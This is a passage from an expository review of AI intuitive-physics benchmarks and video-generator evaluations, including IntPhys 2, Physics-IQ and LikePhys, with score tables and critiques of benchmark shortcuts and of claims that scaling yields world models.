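The videos again come in matched sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. In the two possible videos, the ball changes direction when it hits a brick obstacle and rolls straight on when the path is clear. The two impossible videos swap these outcomes. Each motion is therefore possible in one video and impossible in another, so a model has to take the obstacle into account to judge which videos are possible.

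The original IntPhys showed half of its violations in plain view, but IntPhys 2 hides them all, either behind something in the scene or by moving the camera away and back. The newer scenes also have moving shadows, realistic lighting and detailed backgrounds.

The main split has 1,012 videos at three levels of difficulty, from coloured shapes in simple surroundings to realistic objects in cluttered ones. A held-out split has 344 videos, all with moving cameras, and Meta keeps the answers secret. The remaining 60 videos are for debugging and include three copies of each scene that look the same to people but differ slightly, for example in how the clouds move, so researchers can check whether such details change a model's answer.

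### Scores in 2025

| Accuracy (%) | IntPhys 2, main | IntPhys 2, held-out | Original IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 53.2 | – |
| Qwen-VL 2.5 | 52.3 | 49.1 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.3 | 52.1 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6 | 56.1 | 56.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 59.4 |
| Cosmos | 49.4 | 48.8 | 85.4 |
| V-JEPA | 53.8 | 54.7 | 98.3 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5 | 56.4 | 87.2 |
| People | 96.4 | 92.4 | – |

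The first four models are vision-language models, which judged one video at a time, as people did. The other four predict video, and the researchers compared each model's surprise at the two videos in a pair, which is an easier task. The main scores are also inflated because each is the model's best from about a dozen runs with different settings. On the held-out split, each model had only one run. Random guessing would usually score within about 5 points of 50% on that split's 344 single videos, and within 7 or 8 points on its 172 pairs. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash scored outside its range, and only slightly.

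The results for each principle are similarly weak. Each cell gives the score with a fixed camera, then with a moving one.

| Accuracy (%), fixed / moving | Gemini 2.5 Flash | V-JEPA 2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence | 64.4 / 58.8 | 59.6 / 57.4 | 100 / 99.3 |
| Immutability | 59.6 / 64.0 | 55.8 / 58.7 | 97.1 / 90.4 |
| Continuity | 54.8 / 55.2 | 57.7 / 75.0 | 99.0 / 94.4 |
| Solidity | 55.8 / 56.4 | 46.2 / 58.5 | 96.2 / 95.2 |

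V-JEPA 2's score of 75% on continuity stands out, but it is the best of several runs on a small set of videos. The paper warns against drawing strong conclusions from such results.

The vision-language models' scores also depended heavily on prompt wording, and most of the models did worse when given more frames, even though extra frames should make it easier to follow an object.

The human scores are majority votes. Three people rated each video from 1 (completely implausible) to 4 (very plausible), after watching ten possible examples. Voting makes a group look better than its members. If each person is right with probability p and they err independently, the majority is right with probability

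3p² − 2p³

A majority score of 96.4% then corresponds to about 89% for one person, and 92.4% to about 83%. People's errors probably overlap, which would make the individual scores somewhat higher. Even 83% is much better than people did on the hidden events in the original IntPhys, where they misjudged 30% to 47% of single videos. IntPhys 2 therefore seems easier for people than the original, although it is harder for models.

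### A flaw in the original test

*Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found that models can recognise the impossible IntPhys videos without using any physics. Each impossible video joins parts of two possible ones, and each possible video has its own faint noise pattern, which people don't notice because it varies by only about 1 or 2 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. A model can recognise an impossible video by the abrupt change in this pattern at the join, which possible videos don't have.

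The researchers wrote a simple detector to measure how much this gives away. It finds the first frame in which two matched videos differ and picks the video whose still background changes more at that point. The detector does not model objects or motion, but it chose correctly in 99.8% of 6,480 pairs.

When a screen hides the event, the join can come seconds before the screen drops. A model that responds to the noise can therefore favour the right answer before the video shows that an object is missing or extra. This may be how V-JEPA got nearly all the hidden jumps right, even though most people miss them. The earlier check with untrained networks might not have caught the problem, because a network may need training before it responds to such a faint change.

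Villar-Corrales and colleagues then rebuilt each impossible video. Where a pixel was within three brightness steps of the same pixel in the possible video, they replaced it with the possible video's pixel. This removes the change in noise and leaves the physical event. AVJ-WM in the table below is their own model, which predicts upcoming video and sound in latent space.

| Pairs judged correctly (%) | Original IntPhys | Rebuilt IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
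|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, middle size | 87.3 | 69.4 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2, largest size | 64.3 | 64.7 | 51.8 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 92.4 | 64.6 | 47.2 |
| AVJ-WM | 99.4 | 70.8 | 49.0 |

Three of the four models lost between 18 and 29 points when only the noise changed. The largest V-JEPA 2's score did not fall, so not every model depended on the noise. The comparison did not include the original V-JEPA, so it is unknown how much of its 98% score depended on the noise. But that score is now much weaker evidence of intuitive physics, because the videos in a pair differed in more than the violation.

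The remaining scores of 65% to 71% are clearly above chance, but they don't require any grasp of hidden objects. Half of the IntPhys scenarios show the violation in plain view. A model that spotted all of these and guessed on the rest would score

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%

which is more than any of the four achieved. The same model would score 50% on IntPhys 2, where every violation is out of sight, and that is roughly what these models do score. Separate results for visible and hidden events in the rebuilt videos would show whether this is the right explanation.

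### Memory, cameras and scenery

*IntPhys 2* attributes the drop partly to memory. Models such as V-JEPA process only 16 to 32 frames at a time, so covering a long interruption requires skipping frames, which makes the motion harder to follow.

A longer memory has not been enough to do well on IntPhys 2, however. AVJ-WM can use up to 64 seconds of earlier video. Villar-Corrales and colleagues showed it a scene for 8 seconds, then 48 seconds of unrelated footage, then the scene again. The model's predictions four seconds ahead were 8.4% more accurate than when it had never seen the scene, but it still scored only 49.0% on the benchmark. Remembering what a place looks like may not help much with remembering that a particular object was behind a wall.

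V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 did slightly better with moving cameras than with fixed ones, so camera movement is unlikely to be the main cause of their errors. The scores also don't suggest that realistic scenery is the main problem, since V-JEPA 2 scored higher on the hard videos (59.4%) than on the easy ones (54.0%).

Another possible cause is a weak surprise signal. The signal was already tiny on the original IntPhys, and ordinary variation in a scene, such as drifting clouds and moving shadows, could easily outweigh it even if the model had detected the violation.

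### Where models stand in 2026

General-purpose models have improved a great deal since the first results. Villar-Corrales and colleagues cite scores of 77.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 74.6% for Google's Gemini-4 Argon, about 20 points above the best vision-language model of 2025. These scores come from a dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. The centre runs the models itself to give them all the same tests, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

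Video-predicting models have made no such progress. When Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2, V-JEPA 2.1 and several newer models, all of them scored within the range expected from random guessing, even though they had the easier task of comparing two videos. The middle-sized V-JEPA 2 scored 59.2% on continuity, at the edge of that range, so its earlier 75% with moving cameras was probably partly due to the choice of settings. General-purpose models are now well ahead, the reverse of the ranking on the original IntPhys.

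GPT-6 Astra still scores 15 to 19 points below the human majority vote, depending on which split the human score comes from. It is roughly 6 to 11 points below the estimated score of a single person. The scores alone do not show whether the newer models track the hidden objects or use some other cue.

Meta also runs a public ranking for IntPhys 2 and two related benchmarks. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* uses only the held-out split, and submitting answers there is the only way to get a score on that split. One of the related benchmarks, CausalVQA, has 793 pairs of held-out questions about real-world scenes. A model might have to predict what will happen next, or what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The third benchmark uses a different method to block shortcuts.

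### The same question with opposite answers

MVPBench, short for Minimal Video Pairs, matches videos that look almost the same but have opposite answers to the same question. For example, one clip might show a hand placing a cup on a book and the other a hand taking the cup off, and the question might be whether the cup ends up on the book. Punzo and colleagues explain that a model has to answer correctly for both videos, which makes it much harder to succeed by using superficial cues in the picture or the wording.

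With two possible answers, random guessing gets both right in 25% of pairs. A model that ignores the videos and answers from the question alone gives the same answer twice and scores zero. V-JEPA 2, combined with a language model to answer questions, scored 44.5% in 2025. If its errors on the two videos were independent, its ordinary accuracy on individual questions would be about 67%, since 0.67² is about 0.45.

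### Remembered facts and altered laws

A model can also do well by remembering how the world usually works. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with more than 3,300 combinations of video and text, each with a numerical answer such as an object's size, speed or acceleration. Vision-language models often gave plausible but numerically wrong answers, and they relied more on remembered facts than on the video and text they were given.

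An invented example shows the difference. A video alone gives distances only in pixels, so the text has to supply a real measurement. Suppose it gives the width of a ball as 0.2 metres. The ball is 40 pixels wide on the screen and moves 300 pixels in one second:

speed = 300 pixels per second × (0.2 metres / 40 pixels) = 1.5 metres per second

If the text gave the width as 2 metres instead, the correct answer would be 15 metres per second. A model that gets the ordinary case right by relying on how fast balls usually roll, without measuring anything, might still answer 1.5.

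Another benchmark, InPhyRe, shows a model scenes that follow an altered physical law, which the model has to work out. For example, a light ball might always stop a heavy one and send it back. To predict the next collision correctly, the model has to learn from the scenes instead of relying on what it remembers about ordinary collisions. A person might also find this difficult, because intuitive physics consists largely of expectations about the ordinary world. A low score would therefore show that a model is inflexible, but not that it lacks those expectations.

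### IntPhys-X: combining sight and sound

The tests so far use silent video, but people also learn about objects from the sounds they make. The work that exposed the flaw in IntPhys also introduced IntPhys-X, in which a model can find the answer only by combining sight and sound. In one item, a silent video shows someone striking a drum. The model then receives two soundtracks, one with two strikes and one with three, and must choose the one that matches the video. Both soundtracks are ordinary, so they give no clue to the answer without the video. In other items, the model receives one soundtrack and chooses between two silent videos.

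Five of the tests work this way. The two options differ in the number of strikes, their timing, or the object's size, material or position. Each test has 5,000 computer-generated examples, and all but the position test also have 1,000 real recordings. The table compares people with Gemini-4 Argon and JEP-AV, a model from the same researchers that learns from video and sound together.

| Accuracy (%), computer-made / real | People | JEP-AV | Gemini-4 Argon |
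|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 98.7 / 99.3 | 74.2 / 76.9 | 55.8 / 78.2 |
| Timing | 95.0 / 94.5 | 83.7 / 78.4 | 55.2 / 76.2 |
| Size | 89.9 / 91.3 | 50.9 / 63.4 | 65.8 / 69.5 |
| Material | 96.6 / 93.5 | 45.5 / 66.6 | 58.5 / 79.0 |
| Position | 94.5 / – | 50.0 / – | 49.9 / – |

Both models average about 65%, but JEP-AV does best on number and timing, while Gemini does much better on real recordings than on computer-made ones, especially for material. Villar-Corrales and colleagues suspect that Gemini recognises a familiar object and recalls how such objects sound, instead of judging the material from what it sees and hears. Such recall would help less with the computer-made pairs, which are designed to differ in only one respect.

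Some of the low scores have simpler causes. JEP-AV receives only one audio channel, so it cannot locate a sound by comparing left and right. Gemini receives both channels but still scores at chance. Several models also receive only a few frames per second. When people watched the computer-made timing videos at two frames per second, their accuracy fell from 95.0% to 72.1%.

AVJ-WM scored 88.2% on timing in real recordings, the best of any model, but only 43.5% on the computer-made versions. It had trained on natural video, so the change in appearance alone may have caused the drop.

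Three further tests use unfamiliar sounds whose meaning the model has to learn from an introductory clip:

| Test | What the model has to work out | People (%) | Gemini-4 Argon (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | Which sequence of lights matches a sequence of tones | 90.3 | 66.1 |
| Random Walk | Where two characters end up after a series of hops | 84.7 | 60.9 |
| 3-Cups | Which cup hides the ball after several swaps | 84.4 | 50.8 |

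In Random Walk, the order of the hops doesn't matter, so a model can count how often each character moves left and right. Gemini's score rose from 60.9% to 75.7% when the prompt included a hint that counting was enough. In Simon, a model only needs to compare the two options at the moment they differ.

No such shortcut works in 3-Cups. Suppose the ball starts under the left cup. Swapping the left and middle cups, then the middle and right cups, puts the ball on the right. Reversing the order puts it in the middle, because the first swap no longer moves it. The model is told about three or four swaps but doesn't see them, so it has to track the ball through each one. None of the models tested beat chance.

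This looks like a failure to track a hidden object, but the model may also have failed to learn which sound stands for which swap. Gemini's modest score on Simon suggests that it has trouble learning such pairings. Replacing the sounds with written descriptions of the swaps would show whether it can follow the ball when it knows which swaps were made.

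## Video generators: does realistic footage obey physics?

Generated footage can look convincing and still be physically wrong. Some developers nevertheless present video generators as future simulators of the physical world, because predicting every video correctly would require knowing how objects behave. With real footage, it is hard to tell whether a generator has learned physical laws or is repeating what it has seen before, so one group of researchers began with simulated scenes whose laws they had set.

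### A small world with known laws

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained generators on two-dimensional videos of three simple events: a ball moving sideways at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball with some sideways speed falling in a curve. The training sets contained 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos, and the generators had between 22.5 million and 310 million parameters. Each generator received the first three frames of a video, which are enough to show how fast a ball is moving, and produced the rest.

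The researchers then located each ball in the generated frames, calculated its velocity and compared it with the simulator's:

error = average of | generated velocity − true velocity |

The average covers all balls and frames. Measuring the simulator's own videos this way gives an error of 0.010 for the ball at constant speed, so a generator can't be expected to do better.

When the test videos used sizes and speeds from the training range, larger generators and more training data reduced the error. For constant motion, it fell from 0.022 for the smallest generator with the least data to 0.012 for the largest with the most.

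Outside the training range, the largest generator's error was 0.427, about 36 times its error within the range. More data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. The middle-sized generator's error was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. An extra generator with 456 million parameters did no better.

Kang and colleagues used PHYRE's simulator to test a third condition, new combinations of familiar objects. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as a jar or a standing stick, which makes 70 possible combinations. They trained the generators on 6, 30 or 60 of these, with 100,000 videos of each, and then had them continue scenes from ten combinations not used in training. People marked the results that looked physically implausible.

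| Combinations in training | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

A smaller generator trained on all 60 combinations produced implausible videos 24% of the time for new combinations, so size mattered too. Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should collect more varied combinations, not just more video. That is plausible, but the number of videos grew tenfold as combinations were added, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

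The 10% figure is also lenient, because a video can look plausible and still show the wrong outcome. In one example, a ball and a gap differ in width by about a pixel, and the generated video shows a believable but incorrect result. A PHYRE player who relied on it would lose the attempt.

### Copying the nearest training case

To see how the generators go wrong, Kang and colleagues then trained one on balls moving at speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 or 3.75 to 4.0, with nothing in between, and gave it opening frames of a ball at a middle speed. The generated ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the two training ranges, although nothing had pushed it. With a narrower gap, the generator reproduced most of the missing speeds correctly. In the collision videos, it was also accurate on missing combinations of speeds, as long as training examples surrounded them.

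This pattern suggests that the generators fill in between nearby examples rather than learn a law that holds at any speed. In another experiment that supports this reading, a generator trained only on fast balls moving right made slow balls move too fast. When the researchers added mirror images of the training videos, a slow ball moving right would sometimes turn round and move left. Kang and colleagues suggest that the generator had matched it to a mirrored video. A slow ball barely moves in three frames, so it may look almost as much like a fast ball moving left as one moving right.

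They tested features in pairs to find out which ones decide the match. One generator was trained on red balls and blue squares. When given a blue ball, it turned the ball into a blue square right after the opening frames, and it turned a red square into a red ball. This happened in all 1,400 test cases, so colour outweighed shape. Another generator was trained on small red balls and large blue ones. In 202 test cases with the pairings swapped, it always kept the colour and changed the size. Ranked from most to least influential, the features were colour, size, velocity and shape.

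These transformations violate shape constancy, one of the principles that IntPhys tests. But the generators had seen only red balls and blue squares, so they had no evidence that colour and shape can vary independently. Ordinary footage contains plenty of that evidence, so the order may not hold for large commercial generators.

### Physics-IQ: continuing a filmed experiment

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test for those larger generators, built from real footage and first released in January 2025. The test, Physics-IQ, consists of 66 experiments on solid objects, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. In one, a row of dominoes falls with a rubber duck standing in the middle. In others, a kettlebell or a piece of paper lands on a pillow. The researchers ran each experiment twice and filmed it from three angles with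 fixed cameras, which gave 396 eight-second videos.

A generator receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of that clip if it cannot take video input, and usually a written description. It then has to produce the next five seconds. In the domino experiment, the clip ends after the first domino has tipped but before it touches the second.

A program then marks every pixel that changes noticeably between frames and compares the marked areas in the real and generated videos:

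overlap = pixels that changed in both videos / pixels that changed in either

If each video has 1,000 changed pixels and 500 of them coincide, the overlap is 500 / 1,500, or 0.33. Three versions of this measure check where something moves (S), where and when it moves (T), and where and how much it moves (W). A fourth measure, E, is the average squared difference in pixel values. The repeat recording shows how well a perfect generator could do, because even the same experiment never turns out exactly the same twice. With r marking the values for the two real recordings, the score is

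score = 100 × [ (S/Sᵣ + T/Tᵣ + W/Wᵣ) / 3 − (E − Eᵣ) ]

For Runway Gen 3, a commercial generator, the published values give

100 × [ (0.201/0.678 + 0.115/0.535 + 0.116/0.577) / 3 − (0.015 − 0.002) ] ≈ 22.5

which is close to its published score of 22.8. The separate ratios are 0.30, 0.21 and 0.20, so Runway was better at placing the motion than at timing it.

The best of the eight systems, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5 when given several frames. OpenAI's original Sora came last with 10.0. Sora often cut to a new shot, which the score penalises heavily, and Motamed and colleagues expected it to do much better if it kept the camera still. A low score can therefore reflect a failure to follow instructions as well as poor physics.

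Human judgements broadly agree with the scores. In 200 comparisons between a real and a generated video, people judged the generated one more physically plausible only three times. When they compared generators with each other, they preferred the higher-scoring one in three of four match-ups.

*Probing Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems* introduces Morpheus, a benchmark in which generators continue 130 real videos of rigid objects. It checks whether the motion obeys the conservation laws that apply, under which quantities such as energy stay constant, so a continuation can differ from the recording and still pass. Generators did poorly on this test too, even with careful prompts and a real clip to start from.

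### Looking real and being right

Motamed and colleagues also measured how real the videos looked by showing Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video of the same experiment and asking which was generated. Gemini was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, barely better than guessing, and 86.9% of the time for one version of Google's Lumiere. Sora's videos looked the most real but were the least physically accurate.

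Across all eight systems, the correlation between realism and the Physics-IQ score was −0.46, which is not statistically significant, though with so few systems only a very strong correlation would be. The negative correlation also depends on Sora; among the other seven systems, the correlation is about +0.2. Sora shows that a generator can look realistic while scoring poorly on physics, but the data don't show that realism and physics are unrelated in general.

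Individual videos show the same problem. In a scene where a burning match goes into water, Runway produced photorealistic footage of a candle appearing from nowhere and lighting up. Lumiere turned a red pool table green at the start of a video, probably because most pool tables in its training footage were green. This resembles the copying that Kang and colleagues found, although here the colour was what changed.

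### Newer generators and a corrected test

Scores have risen since then. Internò and colleagues report 50.0 for MAGI-1, a generator with 24 billion parameters, when it continues a three-second clip. They raised this to 64.5 by generating 16 continuations for each experiment and keeping the one scored as most regular by their still-image networks. Choosing by V-JEPA 2's prediction error gave 62.3, and always choosing the continuation closest to the real outcome would have given 72.9. This suggests that the 16 continuations often include one better than MAGI-1's typical output.

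Part of the gain may come from avoiding stray movement, since the chosen videos tended to contain less motion. The paper also lists identical overlap scores for three different generators, so those scores need checking.

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) set out to correct faults in the benchmark. Of the 198 videos used for scoring, 69 had an unclear or wrong description. For example, one description of a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck did not give the ball's speed. Fifty-nine videos, including some of those 69, contained movement unrelated to the experiment, which a generator could not have predicted or which came only from the apparatus.

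The researchers rewrote the descriptions, removed the unrelated movement from the comparison and changed the formula. The new score averages four ratios for each video and caps each at 1, so that every experiment counts equally. They then tested six generators, including OpenAI's Sora 2 and xAI's Grok Imagine Video.

| Generator | Rank, original test | Rank, corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video and HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
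| Wan 2.2 | 1 | 3 |
| Cosmos3-N | 5 | 4 |
| Sora 2 | 6 | 5 |
| P-Video | 4 | 6 |

Sora 2 gained the most from the new descriptions, mainly because it moved the camera less. Wan 2.2 was the only generator whose total score fell. It lost the most when the researchers removed movement unrelated to the physics, so part of its original lead came from that movement.

These ranks apply to the generators as of spring 2026, and a commercial system can change without a new name. Sora 2 did noticeably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025.

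### Testing likelihood instead of footage

A generator might produce faulty footage and still assign a higher probability to possible events than to impossible ones. *LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adapting violation of expectation to diffusion models, the most common type of video generator. During training, a diffusion model receives videos with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. It usually predicts the noise more accurately for videos like those it trained on, so a small error roughly indicates that the model assigns the video a high probability.

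The test uses pairs of simulated videos that look alike except that one breaks a physical rule. For example, a ball may bounce too high or a shadow may vanish. The researchers add the same noise to both videos at ten different strengths and average the model's errors for each video. The model gets the pair wrong if its average error is at least as high for the possible video as for the impossible one. Guessing would get 50% of the pairs wrong.

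Twelve open generators had average error rates between 43.6% and 60.8%. Those averages hide large differences between the 12 kinds of scene, as these examples show:

| Pairs judged wrongly (%) | Hunyuan T2V | Wan 2.1, 14B | CogVideoX-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging pendulum | 21.7 | 13.3 | 63.3 |
| Falling droplet | 40.0 | 15.0 | 50.0 |
| Orbiting shadow | 38.3 | 16.7 | 18.3 |
| Waving cloth | 77.1 | 34.3 | 81.4 |
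| River | 68.0 | 64.0 | 40.0 |
| Average of all 12 scenes | 43.6 | 43.8 | 48.2 |

CogVideoX-2B was wrong on 81.4% of the cloth pairs, well above the 50% expected from guessing. It distinguished the two videos well but consistently preferred the impossible one. Yuan and colleagues suggest that some impossible events are easier to model because they are visually simpler. V-JEPA 2 showed a similar weakness, with lower prediction error when a ball fell straight through a platform. An average near 50% can therefore result from strong preferences in opposite directions.

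All the models had high error rates on violations of conservation of momentum and mass, but they handled shadows more reliably. Models that produce more frames at a time generally did better. Yuan and colleagues also report that larger models consistently beat smaller ones. In their results, the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 had a lower error rate than the 1.3-billion version (43.8% against 48.0%), but CogVideoX-5B did slightly worse than CogVideoX-2B (49.8% against 48.2%).

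To check whether the test reflects the physics in generated footage, the researchers had people rate the physics in 120 videos per model. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.44 with the LikePhys ranking. The correlation was 0.39 for VideoPhy, an automatic judge trained on human ratings, and −0.09 for its successor, VideoPhy-2. LikePhys therefore matched the human ranking better than the other automatic methods compared, but only moderately well. It also requires access to a model's noise predictions, so outsiders can't apply it to closed systems such as Sora.

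### What still-image networks detect in the same videos

Each of the still-image networks that Internò and colleagues used picked the impossible video in 78% to 81% of LikePhys pairs, while the best generator did so in 56%. Many of the violations must therefore be detectable without knowledge of physics. The method also cannot tell a video played backwards from the original, because both change equally smoothly.

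Their 93.3% on IntPhys 2 is much less convincing. Separately, the four networks scored only 59% to 62%. Internò and colleagues describe their combined method as following whichever network is most confident, but the scores look as if a pair counted as correct whenever any of the four was right. By that rule, four coin flips would score

1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%

Three small sets of extra videos support the same conclusion. Each network alone was right on 9 to 11 of the 18 pairs, about what guessing would give, while the combination was right on all 18. The separate scores are therefore a better guide, and on IntPhys 2 they are only modestly above chance.

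### Physical information inside a generator

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) argue that generators encode more physics than their footage shows. They tested small versions of three open generators, Wan, CogVideoX and LTX, which turn noise into video in many small steps. For existing videos from IntPhys and InfLevel, they ran these steps in reverse, from the video back to noise. This closely approximated the internal states the generator would have passed through if it had produced the video itself.

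They then trained a linear probe on each layer to label single videos as possible or impossible. Halfway through the process, the probes for Wan were right 81.3% of the time on average, compared with 71.4% for a V-JEPA 2 model. Wan's best layer reached 88.9%. As with V-JEPA 2, the probes were most accurate in the middle layers or somewhat later.

Other probes recovered quantities rather than yes-or-no answers. On Kang and colleagues' videos of falling balls, these probes recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly from all three generators. They recovered its starting speed almost perfectly from two generators and somewhat less well from Wan.

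The results also depended on following the generator's path closely. With 20 large steps instead of 100 small ones, the reversed process still led back to a good copy of the video, but the probe's accuracy fell from 82% to 57%. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the physical information lies in the path from noise to video rather than in its endpoints.

They stress that probes scored only 50%, or chance, on the compressed video that enters the generator, so the generator must have built the information itself. On IntPhys, however, a probe that averages over the whole video, as the probes on the layers did, would almost certainly score about 50% on the compressed video. The possible and impossible videos in each set contain the same frames, so their averages barely differ. A score above chance shows that the generator relates frames to one another, but it could be tracking an object or just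 detecting an abrupt change.

Impossible IntPhys videos contain a telltale change in noise that a probe trained on labelled examples could learn to use, so the second explanation is a serious possibility. On IntPhys 2, the same kind of probe reached only about 55% to 68%, and the results were roughly the same for the generators as for V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE. Those videos are harder in other ways too, so the drop doesn't prove that the probes had relied on the noise.

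The claimed gap between knowledge and output also depends on comparing separate studies. Esmati and colleagues cite other work as evidence that generators break physical laws, but did not measure how often these three do so in the same scenes. LikePhys offers some support, since versions of the same three generators preferred the possible video in only 52% to 55% of its pairs. But a probe learns from labelled examples, while LikePhys uses the generator's predictions directly.

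In a final experiment, the researchers disturbed one layer at a time while a generator was producing a video. Disturbing early layers generally had the largest effect on the video's measured plausibility, even though the probes worked best on later layers. That measure again came from the probes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the footage became less physical or the disturbance only changed the probes' output.

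## Would scale, architecture or interaction close the gap?

V-JEPA and the video generators learned from footage without being taught physics, and they still make mistakes that most people would notice. Researchers disagree about how to fix this. Some expect larger video models to pick up physics as a by-product. Others want models to predict in latent space, or want to build in objects and a physics engine. Others would let models act and experiment, or have language models call or write simulators.

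Supporters of most of these approaches say they are building "world models", but they disagree more than the shared term suggests. In *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, 蒋 (2026) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell as saying it is still unclear what a world model should represent. In the same article, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum describes intelligence as building a mental model of the world and using it to simulate outcomes, which avoids serious mistakes in reality.

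### Physics as a by-product of scale

OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) makes the case for scale using its video generator, Sora. OpenAI expects training on video to produce general abilities, as training on internet-scale text did for language models. In Sora's videos, people and objects often, though not always, persisted while out of sight. OpenAI had not built in any knowledge of objects or three-dimensional space, so it called such abilities "purely phenomena of scale" and concluded that further scaling was a promising path to simulators of the physical world. It also listed failures, including glass that does not shatter properly and objects that appear from nowhere.

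Google DeepMind's *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about the company's video generator, Veo 3. The researchers generated 18,384 videos to test the model on tasks it had not been trained to do. Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes within ten attempts, while Veo 2, released a few months earlier, solved 14%. The researchers describe the scores as a lower bound on the model's ability, because a better prompt or starting image might raise them.

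The evidence on physics is much thinner than the evidence on mazes. Wiedemer and colleagues show examples of burning, floating and falling objects but do not measure physics systematically, since other benchmarks already do. (Three of them had also worked on Physics-IQ, where the generators of the time scored poorly.) They generated 12 videos per example and took a single success as a sign that the model has the ability. Suppose a generator only guesses whether an object floats or sinks. It would be right at least once in 12 tries with probability

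1 − 0.5¹² ≈ 99.98%

They distinguish this kind of success from reliable success, which requires a rate close to 100%. A robot needs reliable success because it cannot tell which of 12 predicted futures is correct.

Veo 3's improvement over Veo 2 also doesn't show the effect of scale alone, since the two generators may differ in training data and design as well as size. In Kang and colleagues' experiments with known physical laws, larger generators did not become accurate outside their training range.

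Supporters of scale can reply that internet video covers a far wider range than those simple scenes, so fewer everyday events fall outside it. Whether this is enough depends on whether a model has to see each whole scene or can learn how pairs of objects affect each other and combine that knowledge. With 1,000 kinds of object, there are about 41 billion possible groups of four, which is far too many to film. There are only 499,500 possible pairs, so internet video might cover most of what a model needs if it can learn from pairs.

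### Predicting a description instead of pixels

Yann LeCun, a co-author of the study in which V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, thinks predicting pixels is the wrong goal. After 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, he left to found AMI, a company that builds world models. AMI reportedly raised $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*), so LeCun now has a large commercial stake in the argument.

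LeCun gave his reasons in a September 2026 talk at ECCV, a computer vision conference. 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* gives the talk in an edited Chinese translation. If a camera films the corner of a room, the next frame may depend on whether someone walks in, and the current frame does not contain that information. He argues that an encoder should therefore discard what nobody can predict and keep the structure that matters for planning.

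A small calculation shows the problem. Suppose a ball will go left or right with equal probability, and a model has to predict the brightness x of a pixel on the left. The true value will be 1 if the ball goes there and 0 if it doesn't. The expected squared error is

0.5 × (1 − x)² + 0.5 × x²

This is smallest at x = 0.5, so the best prediction shows a half-transparent ball on each side, an outcome that will never occur. A latent description could record just that the ball leaves the centre, without the direction.

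Modern generators avoid the blur by producing one possible outcome instead of an average. They also don't work directly on pixels. Sora compresses a video into a latent space, generates there and converts the result back into images. The disagreement is therefore about what the latent space should contain. Sora's needs to keep enough detail to rebuild the picture, while the one LeCun proposes doesn't need to.

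Training that discards detail may discard the wrong things. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) gives evidence that the physical quantities a probe can read from a latent space depend on what the model had to predict. Positions and speeds were easier to read when the model predicted several distances into the future rather than only the next step. In data from real robots, force stayed readable after training when the model both received it as input and had to predict it.

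LeCun also argues that text alone cannot teach a model about the physical world. He compares the public text on the internet with what a child has taken in by the age of four:

text: 30 trillion word pieces × 3 bytes ≈ 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

child: 2 million nerve fibres × 1 byte per second × 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

(The translation gives 60,000 waking hours, but four years contain only about 35,000 hours. The figure of 16,000 used here assumes eleven waking hours a day and gives roughly the total he states.) The comparison is a reason to train on video, but not to prefer predicting latents over predicting pixels, since both kinds of model can use the same footage. Much of what a child sees also changes little from one second to the next, so equal numbers of bytes need not contain equal amounts of information.

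Direct comparisons modestly support latent prediction. Hristov and colleagues trained probes on IntPhys 2 to separate possible from impossible videos. The probes were right 57.9% of the time with V-JEPA 2 and 49.2% with VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels. On the original videos alone, without the recoloured copies, the gap narrowed, with scores of 54.8% and 49.6%. They caution that the two models also differ in architecture and training, so latent prediction alone may not explain the difference.

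*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, keeping reconstruction quality equal while varying the kind of prediction. Latent prediction gave better-looking video than pixel prediction, improving one image-quality score from 9.3 to 8.3 (lower is better). But better-looking video is not necessarily more physically accurate, as Sora's results on Physics-IQ showed.

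### ADEPT: objects and a physics engine built in

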